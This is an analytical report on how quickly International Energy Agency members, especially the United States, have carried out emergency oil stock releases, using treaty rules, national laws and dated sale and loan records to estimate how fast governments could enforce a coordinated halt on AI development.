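# How quickly countries carry out International Energy Agency oil stock releases, and what that suggests about the speed of an AI halt

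## How an IEA oil release works and how its speed is measured

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is a Paris-based organisation of 32 countries, most of them oil importers, that coordinates its members' response when a large part of the world's oil supply suddenly fails. A 1974 treaty, the Agreement on an International Energy Program, set up the agency after the 1973 oil crisis. It requires each member to keep oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of its net imports (imports minus exports). Canada, Mexico and Norway export more oil than they import, so they have no such duty, according to the IEA's public guide, *Oil security and emergency response*. When the IEA (2026) announced its latest release in March 2026, members had over 1.2 billion barrels in emergency stockpiles, and companies held another 600 million under government obligation.

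A collective action is a joint decision by IEA members to make extra oil available, which each member then carries out under its own law. Its purpose is to replace missing oil, so a price rise alone does not justify one. The agency's staff first estimate how much supply the market has lost, and how much of the gap commercial stocks and spare production elsewhere could fill. The executive director then consults the Governing Board, which is made up of senior energy officials from the member countries. This consultation can take as little as 24 hours, according to an IEA (2012) pamphlet on its response system, though the agency's current guide allows a couple of days.

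Each member takes on a share of the total roughly in proportion to its part of the members' combined oil consumption, though some members' contributions differ considerably from this. The plan for January 1991 was to make 2.5 million barrels a day available. The country table in the IEA's official history lists 1.125 million of these for the United States, 350,000 for Japan and 187,000 for Germany. Spain and Sweden pledged to cut consumption instead of releasing stocks. Measures other than stock releases, mostly cuts in consumption, made up about a fifth of the plan. In 2011 all 28 members approved the release, but the oil came from the stocks of eight of the larger ones.

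### What "release" means

Countries keep their emergency oil in three ways. In the United States, the Czech Republic and New Zealand, the government owns it and usually pays for it from the central budget. In Germany, Ireland and Hungary, a separate stockholding agency holds the oil and may sell it only with the government's permission. The governments of Britain, Sweden and Australia own no emergency oil and require importers, refiners or wholesalers to keep a minimum amount in their own tanks. Many members mix these methods. Japan and Korea combine government and company oil, while France and Italy combine agency and company oil. The IEA calls government and agency oil "public stocks" and the oil that companies must hold by law "obligated industry stocks".

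A government or agency releases public stocks by offering them for sale by tender or lending them to companies that will repay in oil. Either way, a buyer or borrower has to take the oil. To release obligated industry stocks, a government temporarily lowers the amount companies must hold, and companies may then use or sell the difference. According to the IEA's 2012 pamphlet, an advantage of company stocks is that the oil is already in the supply chain and so can reach the market very quickly. But companies decide whether to move the oil, because a lower obligation doesn't require them to sell it.

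Countries used all of these methods in 1991, according to a summary by Peter Huggins, a senior IEA official, quoted in the agency's history. The United States offered more than 4 million tonnes of crude for bids, and buyers took about half. Germany's stockholding body offered about 650,000 tonnes of products to its member companies, which also took about half. Japan cut its companies' stockholding obligation by four days' worth of imports, which freed 1.4 million tonnes for them to deliver. Huggins thought the amount made available mattered more than the amount delivered, because the offer alone reassured the market. He may well have been right about the market, but measuring speed requires separating the two, because oil is sometimes delivered weeks after it is made available. Official statements often report only when it was made available.

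### The six collective actions

The IEA has launched six collective actions since its founding:

- January 1991: the start of the air war against Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August.
- September 2005: Hurricane Katrina, which damaged oil platforms, pipelines and refineries around the Gulf of Mexico.
- June 2011: the loss of Libyan oil during that country's civil war.
- March 2022: Russia's invasion of Ukraine.
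- April 2022: the same war, with a second and larger release.
- March 2026: war in the Middle East, which cut oil exports through the Strait of Hormuz to less than a tenth of their earlier level.

Only Hurricane Katrina can have prompted the 2005 action, although the agency's current guide also names Hurricane Rita as a cause. Members decided to act on 2 September, according to an earlier edition of the guide (IEA, 2011), and Rita came ashore about three weeks later. According to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), the 2026 action was still running in mid-October, seven months after the announcement, with about 330 million barrels released and about 100 million to come.

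The record of IEA oil releases may be useful to people planning for an AI halt, a coordinated order by several governments to stop training, or training and running, AI systems above an agreed level. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for building the technical, legal and institutional means of a halt in advance, which it calls an "Off Switch". In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) urges governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI even if they see no need to use it today. The IEA system is a similar standing arrangement for releasing oil stocks, and governments have used it often enough to provide dates for measuring how quickly they act.

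### Five dates and three delays

For any country in any collective action, the following dates are the ones to look for:

1. The IEA announcement, when the agency makes the joint decision public or notifies its members that a plan is in force.
2. The national legal act, meaning the order, decree or formal finding that authorises the release or lowers the obligation.
3. The offer, when the government or agency invites bids or loan requests. For company stocks the equivalent is the day the lower obligation takes effect.
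4. First delivery, when the first released barrel leaves emergency storage for a buyer or borrower.
5. Completion, which can mean either the delivery of the last pledged barrel or the day the IEA declares the action over.

Legal delay is the time from the IEA announcement to the national legal act. Commercial delay is the time that offers, bids and contracts take, plus any wait for a delivery date the buyer chooses. It also includes the days an energy ministry spends drafting its sale notice, although that work is administrative. Physical delay is the time it takes to pump, ship and hand over the oil once a buyer is ready for it.

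The five dates alone do not separate commercial from physical delay. Both occur between the offer and completion, and the list does not include the day a buyer was ready to take the oil. Separating them requires further evidence, such as the date of a contract or a comparison of the rate at which oil left storage with the storage sites' maximum rate. Without it, a six-week gap between sale and delivery might be due to slow pumps or to refiners who did not need the oil until the following month.

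Lowering companies' stockholding obligation leaves fewer records of when oil moves. The legal act and the start of the lower requirement are both dated, often to the same day. After that, the oil sits in a company's tanks with its ordinary commercial stock, and a barrel sold the next week looks like any other sale. Nobody has to log it as an emergency barrel, and the company may decide to sell nothing extra. For example, Hansard (1991) records that the energy secretary, John Wakeham, told parliament on 18 January 1991 that the IEA's notice had come the previous morning and that Britain's 120,000 barrels a day would come from oil companies' stocks. On paper Britain started promptly, but there is no first delivery date to compare with that start. The later return of the obligation to its normal level would not show that oil had moved either.

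The gap in the evidence is mostly in Europe. In the plans members had submitted by 15 March 2026, company stocks made up about 70 per cent of the European pledge and none of the pledge from the Americas (IEA, 2026). The countries with the best delivery records are therefore mainly those that sell public oil, and their experience may be a poor guide to how quickly companies elsewhere respond to a lowered obligation.

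None of the three delays includes the time governments took to decide to act, because measurement starts at the IEA announcement. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, but the IEA did not activate a release until 17 January 1991, 168 days later. Officials waited because other producers had raised output and the market was generally well supplied.

### The American release of 1991

The first collective action is unusually well documented in the United States, whose Strategic Petroleum Reserve holds government crude in salt caverns along the Gulf coast. The sequence below is timed from the evening the president gave the order.

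| Day | Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 January | President George H. W. Bush authorises the release |
| 1 | 17 January | The IEA activates its plan; the Department of Energy issues the sale notice |
| 12 | 28 January | 26 companies submit offers |
| 14 | 30 January | The department selects 13 of them |
| 20 | 5 February | First delivery |
| 49 | 6 March | The IEA ends the collective action |
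| 74 | 31 March | Last delivery |
| 77 | 3 April | The department announces that the sale is complete |

There was no legal delay. The American order was dated a day before the IEA's notification, though this is partly because late evening in Washington is already the next morning in Paris. According to the statement that the president's press secretary issued that night (Fitzwater 1991), the president found that events in the Gulf amounted to a "severe energy supply interruption" under the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, and authorised the energy secretary to draw down the reserve at whatever rate he chose. The statement also links the release to a plan that the IEA had adopted on 11 January, before the fighting, for use if war broke out. The Governing Board had asked members in September to take every necessary decision on a standby basis, and in December it noted that they had done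 so. The overnight authorisation followed months of preparation, which had already settled the triggering event and each country's share, so it is weak evidence of how fast the same governments would have moved without that preparation.

The sale notice came less than 12 hours after the president's order, according to the Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases*. Companies then had 11 days to bid, and the department took two more to choose the winners. The winners had to submit payment and performance guarantees before the department could award contracts and arrange delivery, as the department's *DOE Selects 13 Firms Offering Best Prices for Crude Oil* explains. Crown Petroleum received the first oil four days after its contract was awarded, which puts the award on 1 February, day 16. Notice, bids, selection and paperwork therefore took 16 of the 20 days to first delivery. The physical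 delay for the first barrel was at most four days, including any time Crown needed to arrange transport.

The remaining oil took much longer to move, and the pumps again seem to have had little to do with the delay. Energy Secretary James Watkins said on 30 January that oil could start moving the following week if any buyer could arrange early transport. He expected most of it to go in late February and March, because American companies normally schedule their shipments near the end of each month for the next 30 days. Most of the crude did leave in March, in a drawdown of 67 shipments, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Completes First Emergency Sale of 17.3 Million Barrels* (1991) reports. Buyers had no strong reason to hurry, since the department adjusted each bid for later changes in the market price, and prices fell by about a third before final payment.

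The US pledge of 1.125 million barrels a day gives a way to estimate this wait. At that rate, the 17.3 million barrels would have left the caverns in a little over 15 days. Delivery took 55 days, counting the first and last, at an average of about 315,000 barrels a day. If the reserve could have kept up the pledged rate, about 40 of those days were commercial delay. The estimate is rough because the pledge is not a measured pumping rate, but it agrees with what Watkins said in advance about the shipping calendar.

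The department had offered 33.75 million barrels, which is 30 days at the pledged rate, and sold just over half, although bidders asked for nearly 45 million. About two-thirds of the oil on offer was sour crude, which contains more sulphur, and refiners mostly wanted sweet. Watkins also refused every bid at or below 97.5 per cent of the benchmark price for comparable oil, saying he would not let bargain hunters profit at the taxpayer's expense. The department therefore sold less partly by its own choice, and the last delivery presumably came earlier because there was less oil to move.

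The press release of 3 April 1991 dates the final American shipment, 250,000 barrels to Phibro Energy, to 31 March. The abstract of the Department of Energy's *Strategic Petroleum Reserve*, a report on the year 1991, gives the same end date for the drawdown. In a later history of its releases, the department says that it had delivered the last barrel "by April 3", which could easily be mistaken for the day of delivery. The IEA's Governing Board had ended the collective action on 6 March, 25 days before the final shipment and within a week of the end of the fighting, but American deliveries continued under contracts already signed.

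Whether the United States was on time also depends on which date is used. The IEA plan called for measures to take effect within 15 days of the notification, by 1 February. Crown's contract dates from that day, and its oil arrived four days later. The plan defined taking effect in terms of "additional availability of oil to the market", and by that wording the United States met the deadline even though no oil had yet left the reserve.

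## Time limits in the treaty and in national law

In January 1991, IEA members allowed themselves 15 days to act, which matches a limit in the agency's founding treaty. National laws specify who must sign a release. These texts establish the legal deadline and who has to act, but they don't record what happened.

### The treaty's timetable

Article 19 of the *Agreement on an International Energy Program* (2022), the 1974 treaty as amended, begins with a finding by the Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, that members' oil supplies have fallen, or can reasonably be expected to fall, by a set amount. For the members as a group, that amount is 7 per cent of their average daily consumption. The finding goes to the Management Committee, made up of senior government officials, and then to the Governing Board.

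| Step | Time allowed | Latest day, counting from the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Secretariat reports its finding | No limit | 0 |
| Management Committee meets to check the data | 48 hours | 2 |
| Committee reports to the Governing Board | A further 48 hours | 4 |
| Board meets | 48 hours | 6 |
| Board may still stop, reduce or reschedule the measures | A further 48 hours | 8 |
| Countries implement the measures | 15 days from confirmation | 23 |

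The longest path therefore takes 23 days, unless the Board sets a later date. This assumes that confirmation dates from the end of the 48 hours in which the Board can still object. The wording also allows confirmation to date from the Board's meeting, which would shorten the path to 21 days.

The first step has no time limit, so the Secretariat could in principle study the figures for weeks. Under Article 21, however, any member may ask for a finding, and if the Secretariat has not made one within 72 hours, the member may ask the Management Committee to meet. If the member does so at once, the Board meets no later than nine days after the original request.

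On the ordinary route, the measures go ahead unless a special majority of the Board decides otherwise, so the Board never has to vote in favour. That majority is hard to assemble. Each voting country has three general votes, plus further votes for its oil consumption. Stopping the measures in a group-wide shortage takes 68 general votes, which means at least 23 of the 30 countries in the 2022 voting table, and those countries must also hold 60 per cent of the combined votes. The United States has 45 of the 190 combined votes, but it could not block activation even with 21 allies.

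However, the 15-day limit does not strictly apply to stock releases. Article 12 defines the emergency measures as compulsory cuts in demand and the sharing of available oil among members. Every country must cut its consumption by 7 per cent after a 7 per cent loss of supply, and by 10 per cent after a 12 per cent loss. These measures involve stocks only indirectly, in that a country may use reserves above its required level instead of cutting consumption, and the formula for sharing oil assumes that each country draws down part of its reserve.

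Members have little experience of working to this timetable. In a 2007 book on emergency response, the IEA wrote that members had never used the sharing mechanism, which it called "relatively cumbersome". Article 66 obliges each member to pass whatever laws it needs to carry out the treaty and the Board's decisions. But in the mid-1980s, a decade after the treaty, the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that the United States had neither the authority nor the intention to cut demand by government allocation. It was the only member in that position. American officials also doubted that other governments would impose strict allocation early in a crisis, because voters would dislike it.

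### The flexible procedure

The agency has instead relied on a looser system, Coordinated Emergency Response Measures. The Governing Board created it through decisions in 1981 and 1984, according to a post about the 2005 release on the legal blog Jus Cogens. The treaty's threshold was too rigid, since a smaller loss of oil could also do serious economic damage, particularly if buyers panicked. In 1984 the Board therefore asked members to "respond promptly and appropriately" whether or not a disruption was large enough to activate the treaty's measures. In 1995 it confirmed that members should use coordinated stock releases before oil sharing, whatever the size of the disruption. The 1991 and 2005 releases used the looser system.

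It replaces the sequence of committee meetings with a quick consultation, which members had previously completed within 24 hours, according to the IEA's 2007 book. The current guide gives a couple of days, which is still well short of the eight days that Article 19 allows between finding and confirmation.

The wording on what governments must do next is vague. Each member makes oil available "according to national circumstances", in the words of the IEA's 2011 pamphlet. Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026), a news report on the March 2026 action, includes the same idea. The phrase covers timing as well as the choice between public and company stocks. The IEA's *Energy Supply Security* (2014) lists timing, volume and method among the details that governments decide for themselves at the national stage of a release.

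Neither the pamphlet nor the current guide gives a deadline for national action. The agency's Initial Contingency Response Plan, the procedure for the first month of a crisis, does set one, according to an IEA question-and-answer page that Kearney (2014) reposted on a blog about nuclear energy. The executive director proposes a volume of oil for the first 30 days and consults the members. If they agree, or do not object within a set period, the director issues a Notice of Activation and a press release. Members then tell the agency what they intend to contribute and "commence implementation" within 15 days of the notice.

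The flexible procedure had a 15-day deadline, at least in 2014. With two days of consultation, that allowed about 17 days between the proposal and national action. The evidence is a second-hand copy of an old page, although the current IEA guide still mentions training officials to carry out the plan. Article 19 and the 1991 plan set the same deadline, so the copy is unlikely to be wrong.

As in 1991, a government could presumably meet this deadline before any oil had moved, and there is no later deadline for delivering the oil. The page that Kearney copied does not mention any penalty for a late start. The Board can still ask questions. In March 2026 it met within days of the announcement to review how members were carrying out the release, according to the IEA.

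The loose wording may have been needed to get every member to agree. Under the treaty, the Board needs unanimity to activate measures that the treaty does not provide for, or to impose new obligations on members. It may exempt particular countries from such decisions or attach conditions. The 1991 plan passed unanimously. A stricter timetable would have given any government with slow domestic procedures a reason to vote against it.

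### The European Union's rule

Members that belong to the European Union also have duties under Council Directive 2009/119/EC, which governs emergency oil stocks. Article 20 requires governments to keep contingency plans ready and to have procedures that let their authorities release stocks quickly, effectively and transparently in a major supply disruption. The article sets no number of days for a release.

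The EU directive defines an "effective international decision to release stocks" as any decision in force by the IEA's Governing Board to make oil available through stock releases or additional measures, according to the text published by Parlementaire Monitor, a Dutch parliamentary news site. Once such a decision exists, a government may use its emergency stocks to comply without waiting for the European Commission's permission, but it must inform the Commission immediately. EU law should therefore add little or nothing to the legal delay.

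Governments must also ensure that their stocks are available and physically accessible, and keep an up-to-date register of where the oil is and who owns it. This could save time in a crisis. But the directive lets countries keep part of their stocks in other member states. Luxembourg, which has little storage of its own, held as much as 88 per cent of its required stocks abroad in 2013. The IEA estimated that countries with a large share of their stocks overseas might wait up to six weeks for the oil to arrive, though they could shorten the wait by swapping oil with another country.

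### Who has to sign

In most member countries, one minister coordinates the decision to release emergency oil, according to the IEA's 2007 book. The legal form of the decision varies a good deal. The table gives examples from the IEA's summary of national laws as of 2014.

| Country | Who acts | Form of the act |
|---|---|---|
| United States | President | Finding of a severe energy supply interruption |
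| Belgium | Minister of economic affairs | Ministerial order |
| Netherlands | Minister of economic affairs | Instruction to the stockholding agency and to companies |
| Japan | Minister of economy, trade and industry | Decision to release government oil or lower companies' obligation |
| Germany | Federal economics ministry | Ordinance, a regulation with the force of law |
| Slovak Republic | Government, on a proposal from its reserves administration | Cabinet decision |
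| Turkey | National Oil Stock Commission | Commission decision |

In practice, there is probably little difference in speed between a minister's order, which needs one signature, and a cabinet decision, which needs a meeting. A cabinet can meet the same day if it wants to, and the American finding, which needs the most senior signature in the table, took one evening in 1991.

The conditions on a government's power to release stocks may matter more than the form of that power. Hungarian and Italian law let the ministry release stocks when the IEA declares emergency measures, so officials there need not first prove a shortage at home. In Finland the supply agency could authorise companies to use their obligated stocks only if the companies asked. Polish law is unusually strong because the economy minister can lower companies' stock obligation, as elsewhere, and can also order them to draw down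 their stocks.

Several countries require a more senior decision to restrict the use of oil than to release it. In Japan the minister can release stocks, but only the Council of Ministers can order cuts in demand. Turkey's stock commission can draw on company stocks, while other emergency measures require a decision by the Council of Ministers. In Germany the ministry releases stocks by ordinance, but the federal government must declare that energy supply is in danger before consumption can be limited, unless the limits serve the country's obligations under the IEA treaty. An AI halt would order companies to stop doing something, so it has more in common with a limit on consumption than with a sale of government oil. A halt may therefore face longer legal delays than stock releases do.

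According to the IEA, governments in most member countries take two to seven days in total to settle the details of their contribution, draft the decree or public notice, and begin offering the oil. Delivery to the market then takes between one day and three weeks, or longer for stocks held overseas.

These are general estimates, not records of particular releases. The first mixes legal delay with the start of commercial delay, because it runs up to the offer. In the American release of 1991, the first delivery came 19 days after the sale notice and the last came after 73 days. The upper figure of three weeks therefore looks reasonable for the first delivery from a public sale but far too short for the last.

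### Standing powers in New Zealand

A government can move quickly only if its parliament has already given it the power to act. New Zealand's *International Energy Agreement Act 1976* shows how such a law can work. It took effect on 14 December 1976, two years after the treaty, and its purpose is to let ministers carry out New Zealand's obligations without returning to parliament for each crisis. In the version in force in July 2013, the emergency powers work as follows:

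1. The governor-general, who represents the monarch, proclaims a petroleum emergency with the approval of the Executive Council, the formal meeting of ministers. The treaty's obligations must require emergency measures. The proclamation takes effect when the government publishes it in the official Gazette.
2. The minister consults the producers and suppliers likely to be affected, as far as the minister thinks practicable.
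3. The governor-general makes regulations, by Order in Council, to control the production, supply or use of petroleum.
4. If the regulations allow it, the minister gives directions to individual companies, for example to supply certain customers or to stop supplying others.

The Act sets no waiting period between these steps, so the government could lawfully complete all of them in a day. Parliament receives the regulations afterwards, as soon as practicable. The regulations remain valid even if they conflict with other Acts, and they can protect a company from liability if obeying them means breaking a contract. This gives companies one less reason to delay while their lawyers study the order. A company that disobeys can be fined up to 10,000 New Zealand dollars, which seems unlikely to deter a large oil importer.

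The Act allows more time for building up reserves. Before ordering a company to hold more oil, the minister must explain the proposed order, let the company respond and allow a reasonable time to comply. The minister can give these orders only to companies that have controlled more than 50,000 tonnes of petroleum and engine fuel in New Zealand over the previous 12 months. The government and companies can therefore argue over the orders before a crisis, when a delay does little harm.

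The Act's definition of an emergency has a weakness. The regulations must serve a treaty obligation either to restrain demand or to supply oil to other members. Those measures date from 1974, and the agency has since moved to a procedure that asks each country to contribute according to its circumstances. Such a request may not create the obligation that the proclamation requires. New Zealand may not need the Act for an ordinary release, since by 2014 its government had paid for "tickets", contracts that give the holder the right to buy oil in a crisis. But anyone drafting standing powers for an AI halt would face the same difficulty, because the law has to describe the emergency years before it happens.

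## United States: dated records of sales and loans

The Department of Energy offers oil from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve by public notice, so most steps of an American release have a date. The table gives the five dates for each collective action since 2005, plus the date the department awarded contracts, because that is when selling ends and delivery begins.

| Release | IEA announcement | Legal act | Offer | Contracts | First delivery | Last delivery |
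|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005, sale | 2 September | 2 September | 6 September | 14 September | 26 September | Planned for October |
| 2011, sale | 23 June | By 24 June | 24 June | 11 July | Week of 17 July | By 2 September |
| March 2022, sale | 1 March | By 2 March | 2 March | – | – | Due by 31 May |
| April 2022, sale | By 7 April | By 1 April | 1 April | – | – | Due by 31 July |
| 2026, loans | 11 March | 11 March | 13 March | From 20 March | 20 March | Still to come on 27 November |

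Most of the dates before 2026 come from the Department of Energy's history of its releases, and a dash marks a date missing from that history. For 2011 and 2022, the history omits the date of the president's authorisation, so the table gives the date of the sale notice as the latest possible date. The department could hardly have offered the oil without authorisation.

The legal process delayed the sale by a day at most. Bush's *Memorandum on Finding of a Severe Energy Supply Interruption* (2005) has the same date as the IEA's announcement. In it, he found that Hurricane Katrina had significantly reduced supply, that the price of petroleum products had risen severely as a result, and that the rise could badly harm the economy. He told the energy secretary to use the reserve's standard sales procedures, so officials did not have to design a sale during the emergency.

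The Congressional Research Service brief *Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Bamberger 2006) is almost certainly wrong about which power he used for the 2005 offer. It attributes the offer to a weaker power that Congress added in 1990, which has a less demanding test but allows the sale of at most 30 million barrels over 60 days. The memorandum itself cites the older and stronger power, which has no such limit.

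### Loans and a sale after Hurricane Katrina

Hurricane Katrina made landfall on 29 August 2005. Two days later Energy Secretary Samuel Bodman said the government would release oil from the reserve, and his department began lending crude to refineries whose deliveries had stopped. The first loaned oil moved on 3 September. By then the department had approved loans of 12.6 million barrels, and oil was on its way within 48 hours of a refiner's request, according to the Department of Energy's *President Bush Directs Energy Secretary to Draw Down Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2005).

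The first oil from the sale moved on 26 September, 24 days after the president's finding. The loans from the same reserve after the same storm had taken three days from authorisation to first delivery.

The choice between the two dates also affects how quick the United States looks. The first American delivery came on day 1 of the collective action if the loans count, and on day 24 if only the sale does. The loans began before the IEA acted, and the American pledge was based on the sale, but the department includes both in its total of 20.8 million barrels for the US response to Katrina.

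About half of the 21-day difference arose before any contract was agreed. The first loan agreement seems to date from 1 September, the starting date in a department fact sheet, *Strategic Petroleum Reserve Hurricane Katrina Exchange Contracts*. That is one day after the authorisation, whereas the sale took 12 days to reach the same stage. The department issued its notice of sale on day 4, after a weekend and the Labor Day holiday. Companies then had three days to bid, and the department took five more to choose among the bids. A refiner that wanted a loan skipped these steps because it could ask the department for oil and negotiate terms directly.

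The other ten days came after the contracts were made, since loaned oil moved two days after the first agreement and sold oil moved 12 days after the awards. In 1991 the wait after the awards was six days, so paperwork, transport and pumping could account for perhaps half of the 12 days in 2005.

The rest was probably due to the delivery schedule. The terms of the sale set delivery for October unless a buyer could take the oil earlier, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Production, refining resumes slowly following Katrina* (2005), so the delivery on 26 September was early. Borrowers also chose their own dates, but several were running short of crude and wanted it at once. By the second week of September, ExxonMobil's Baton Rouge refinery was fully operational with borrowed oil. Valero reported that three of its refineries had returned to normal after the department approved its loan.

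The loans and the sale drew on mostly different sites, which complicates the comparison. Of the 13.2 million barrels that the department agreed to lend, 12 million were at Bayou Choctaw in Louisiana, near some of the refineries that needed them. The oil sold came from West Hackberry, Bryan Mound and Big Hill. Only Big Hill supplied both, with Total borrowing up to 1.2 million barrels and Shell buying 200,000. Neither of those deliveries has a published date, so the speed of a loan and a sale from the same site can't be compared. Bayou Choctaw's location may well have saved the first borrowers a day or two, but it seems very unlikely to have saved them ten days.

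Storm damage should have made the loans slower than the sale, because the loans came first. On 6 September, three days after the first loaned oil moved, most of the ten Gulf coast refineries that Katrina had shut were still closed. Transport recovered faster. The Colonial pipeline, which carries fuel from the Gulf to the eastern states, was back at full capacity on 5 September. Officials expected the Louisiana Offshore Oil Port, the main terminal for large tankers, to return to normal by 11 September, before the department had awarded any sale contracts.

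A second storm, Hurricane Rita, may have affected the sale. It came ashore on 24 September near the Texas-Louisiana border, in the same area as West Hackberry, which was to supply 9.3 million of the 11 million barrels sold. The first delivery came two days after landfall from Bryan Mound, farther west, where BP and Marathon had bought 1.5 million barrels for delivery by pipeline. Rita might have delayed a delivery from West Hackberry that would otherwise have come first, but few buyers would have planned one that early under the October schedule.

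Roughly 11 of the 21 days went to procedure, including a holiday weekend. Perhaps six were spent waiting for delivery dates that suited the buyers, and the remaining four or so were due to contract formalities, transport and differences between sites. The estimates of six and four days are based on a comparison with 1991 and could easily be wrong by several days.

Three days is also too low as a general figure for loans. After Hurricane Gustav in 2008, the department received its first loan request on 2 September and quickly approved it, but the first delivery did not begin until 9 September. The Katrina loans started quickly, but deliveries continued in batches through October, by which time buyers were also due to receive the sold oil. Borrowers took only 9.8 million of the 13.2 million barrels, because each contract let them take "up to" the agreed amount.

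The Jones Act could have caused another delay, because it reserves cargo between American ports for American ships, which are scarce. Companies planned to use ships or barges to move 6.5 million of the 11 million barrels sold. But the Department of Homeland Security had waived the rule for reserve oil before the president signed his finding, which ordered the waiver to continue throughout the drawdown. Buyers therefore knew when they bid that they could use foreign ships.

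### Why most of the 2005 oil went unsold

The department offered 30 million barrels and sold 11 million. Half of the offer was sweet crude and half was sour. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve Hurricane Katrina Drawdown and Sale* (2005) lists every bid. Companies bid for 14.8 million of the 15 million barrels of sweet crude and bought 10.8 million. They bid for only 4.4 million barrels of the sour crude and bought 200,000. (The document's own heading puts the sweet bids at 18.8 million barrels, but the individual bids add up to 14.8 million, the figure in the department's later history.)

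So nobody bid for 10.8 million of the 19 million unsold barrels, and almost all of those were sour. The department turned down bids for the other 8.2 million barrels, which were about half sweet and half sour.

The department appears to have rejected bids below a minimum price. The lowest successful bid for sweet crude was $62.25 a barrel, and the highest unsuccessful one was $61.50. For sour crude, Shell won with a bid of $59.76, and the department rejected a bid of $59.09 from the trading company Vitol. The document gives no reason for the rejections, but in 1991 the department had also refused bids it thought were too far below the market. Even if it had accepted every bid in 2005, it would have sold 19.2 million barrels, less than two-thirds of the amount it offered.

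Demand was weak partly because refineries were shut. Bamberger notes that the 2005 hurricanes closed more than 5 million barrels a day of refining capacity. Loans had also already met some of the demand, since the refiners in most urgent need had no reason to wait for an auction. ExxonMobil, Total and Marathon had arranged to borrow up to 4.7 million barrels of sour crude, slightly more than all the bids in the sale combined.

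As in 1991, low take-up left less oil to move, so even if the sale finished early, we could infer little about how long the full pledge would have taken.

### Sales that found buyers, in 2011 and 2022

In 2011 the department offered only sweet crude and sold all of it. Fifteen companies signed 28 contracts for 30.64 million barrels, slightly more than the American pledge of 30 million. This suggests that the trouble in 2005 was partly due to the kind of oil offered.

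But the department took longer to award contracts than it had in 2005. It issued the notice of sale the day after the IEA's announcement and awarded the contracts 17 days later, compared with eight days in 2005. It had more than 90 offers to assess, against 14 after Katrina. The sale was also less urgent, because it was meant to replace Libyan oil that had been missing for months, and no American refinery was about to run out of oil.

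The contracts set delivery for August. Buyers arranged their own transport and dates, and the Department of Energy met some requests for July. Under the planned schedule in the department's *Summary of 2011 SPR Sale*, 8.3 million barrels, or 27 per cent of the total, were to leave before August. The department had fulfilled every contract by 2 September, day 71, according to the same document.

The IEA had wanted the oil on the market within 30 days. By 23 July, day 30, the American schedule called for 4.4 million barrels, about a seventh of the pledge. Pumping speed can explain only a small part of this shortfall. In the busiest week, from 8 to 14 August, the schedule called for 6.05 million barrels, or about 864,000 a day. At that rate the whole sale would have taken 35 days instead of the 46 the department planned. That would have saved about 11 days, while awarding the contracts and waiting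 for the first delivery slots took at least 24.

The 2022 records are less detailed. The department issued its first notice on 2 March, a day after the IEA's announcement, and signed contracts with seven companies for 30.255 million barrels. The notice called for delivery by the end of May, 91 days after the announcement. The records give neither an award date nor a first delivery date, so we can't divide those 91 days between selling and moving the oil.

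The second notice, on 1 April, offered another 30 million barrels for delivery by the end of July. It came six days before Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm announced the larger joint release, so the department was again ready to sell before the international details were public. In the department's history, a sentence about the volume breaks off halfway, and it is unclear whether the total of 180 million barrels includes the oil sold in March. The 2022 releases are good evidence that the United States can authorise and advertise a sale within a day, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it can deliver the oil.

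### The loans of 2026

In March 2026 the government chose to lend the oil. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said on 11 March, the day of the IEA's announcement, that President Donald Trump had authorised the release of 172 million barrels. Deliveries would begin the following week and take about 120 days, according to Fuel Oil News' *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict* (2026). That averages about 1.43 million barrels a day.

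The department calls these loans exchanges, and borrowers repay them with extra barrels. Employ America's *A Quick Reaction to the SPR Exchange* explains that the department can arrange an exchange under its power to acquire oil for the reserve, so the president does not have to find that there is a severe energy supply interruption. The law caused no delay, though it also caused none in 2005, when the president did make a finding. Wright had called the plan a release, and some traders expected a sale until the department clarified its terms on 13 March (Natter, 2026, *U.S. clarifies 172 MMbbl SPR release will be oil exchange*).

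On the same day, the department invited bids, due by 17 March, for the first 86 million barrels. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Initiates Strategic Petroleum Reserve Emergency Exchange* (2026) said that early deliveries should start by the end of the following week. Deliveries started on 20 March, the day the department awarded the contracts.

Unlike the Katrina loans, these went through competitive bidding. That makes them a useful check on why the 2005 sale took 24 days.

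| Stage | 2005 sale (days) | First loans of 2026 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| IEA announcement to offer | 4 | 2 |
| Offer to bid deadline | 3 | 4 |
| Bid deadline to contracts | 5 | 3 |
| Contracts to first delivery | 12 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 9 |

The competition took eight days from offer to contracts in 2005 and seven in 2026. Nearly all of the time saved in 2026 came after the contracts, and the most obvious reason is that the department planned for immediate delivery that year and for October delivery in 2005. A competitive process seems to add about a week to a release, and selling oil did not require the longer wait in 2005.

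But the first delivery in 2026 was very small. The reserve's level fell by only 378,000 barrels in the week to 27 March, according to the weekly figures in Bud's Offshore Energy's *172 million barrel withdrawal* (2026). At the planned rate, that would have taken about six and a half hours. The department's claim of "record speeds" is true of the first barrel, but the release as a whole soon fell far behind schedule.

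The table compares deliveries with the plan, assuming a steady 1.43 million barrels a day from 20 March.

| Date in 2026 | Out of the reserve (million barrels) | Planned by then (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 March | 0.4 | 10 |
| 17 April | More than 10 | 40 |
| 11 May | About 35 | 75 |
| 11 September | About 130 | 172 |
| 16 October | About 133 | 172 |
| 27 November | About 145 | 172 |

The April and May figures are the department's delivery totals. The other figures are declines in the reserve's level since 20 March, so they may include other movements of oil, such as loans after storms. The September level comes from Global Energy Flow's *US Oil Inventories & SPR Level Today* and the October level from Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026).

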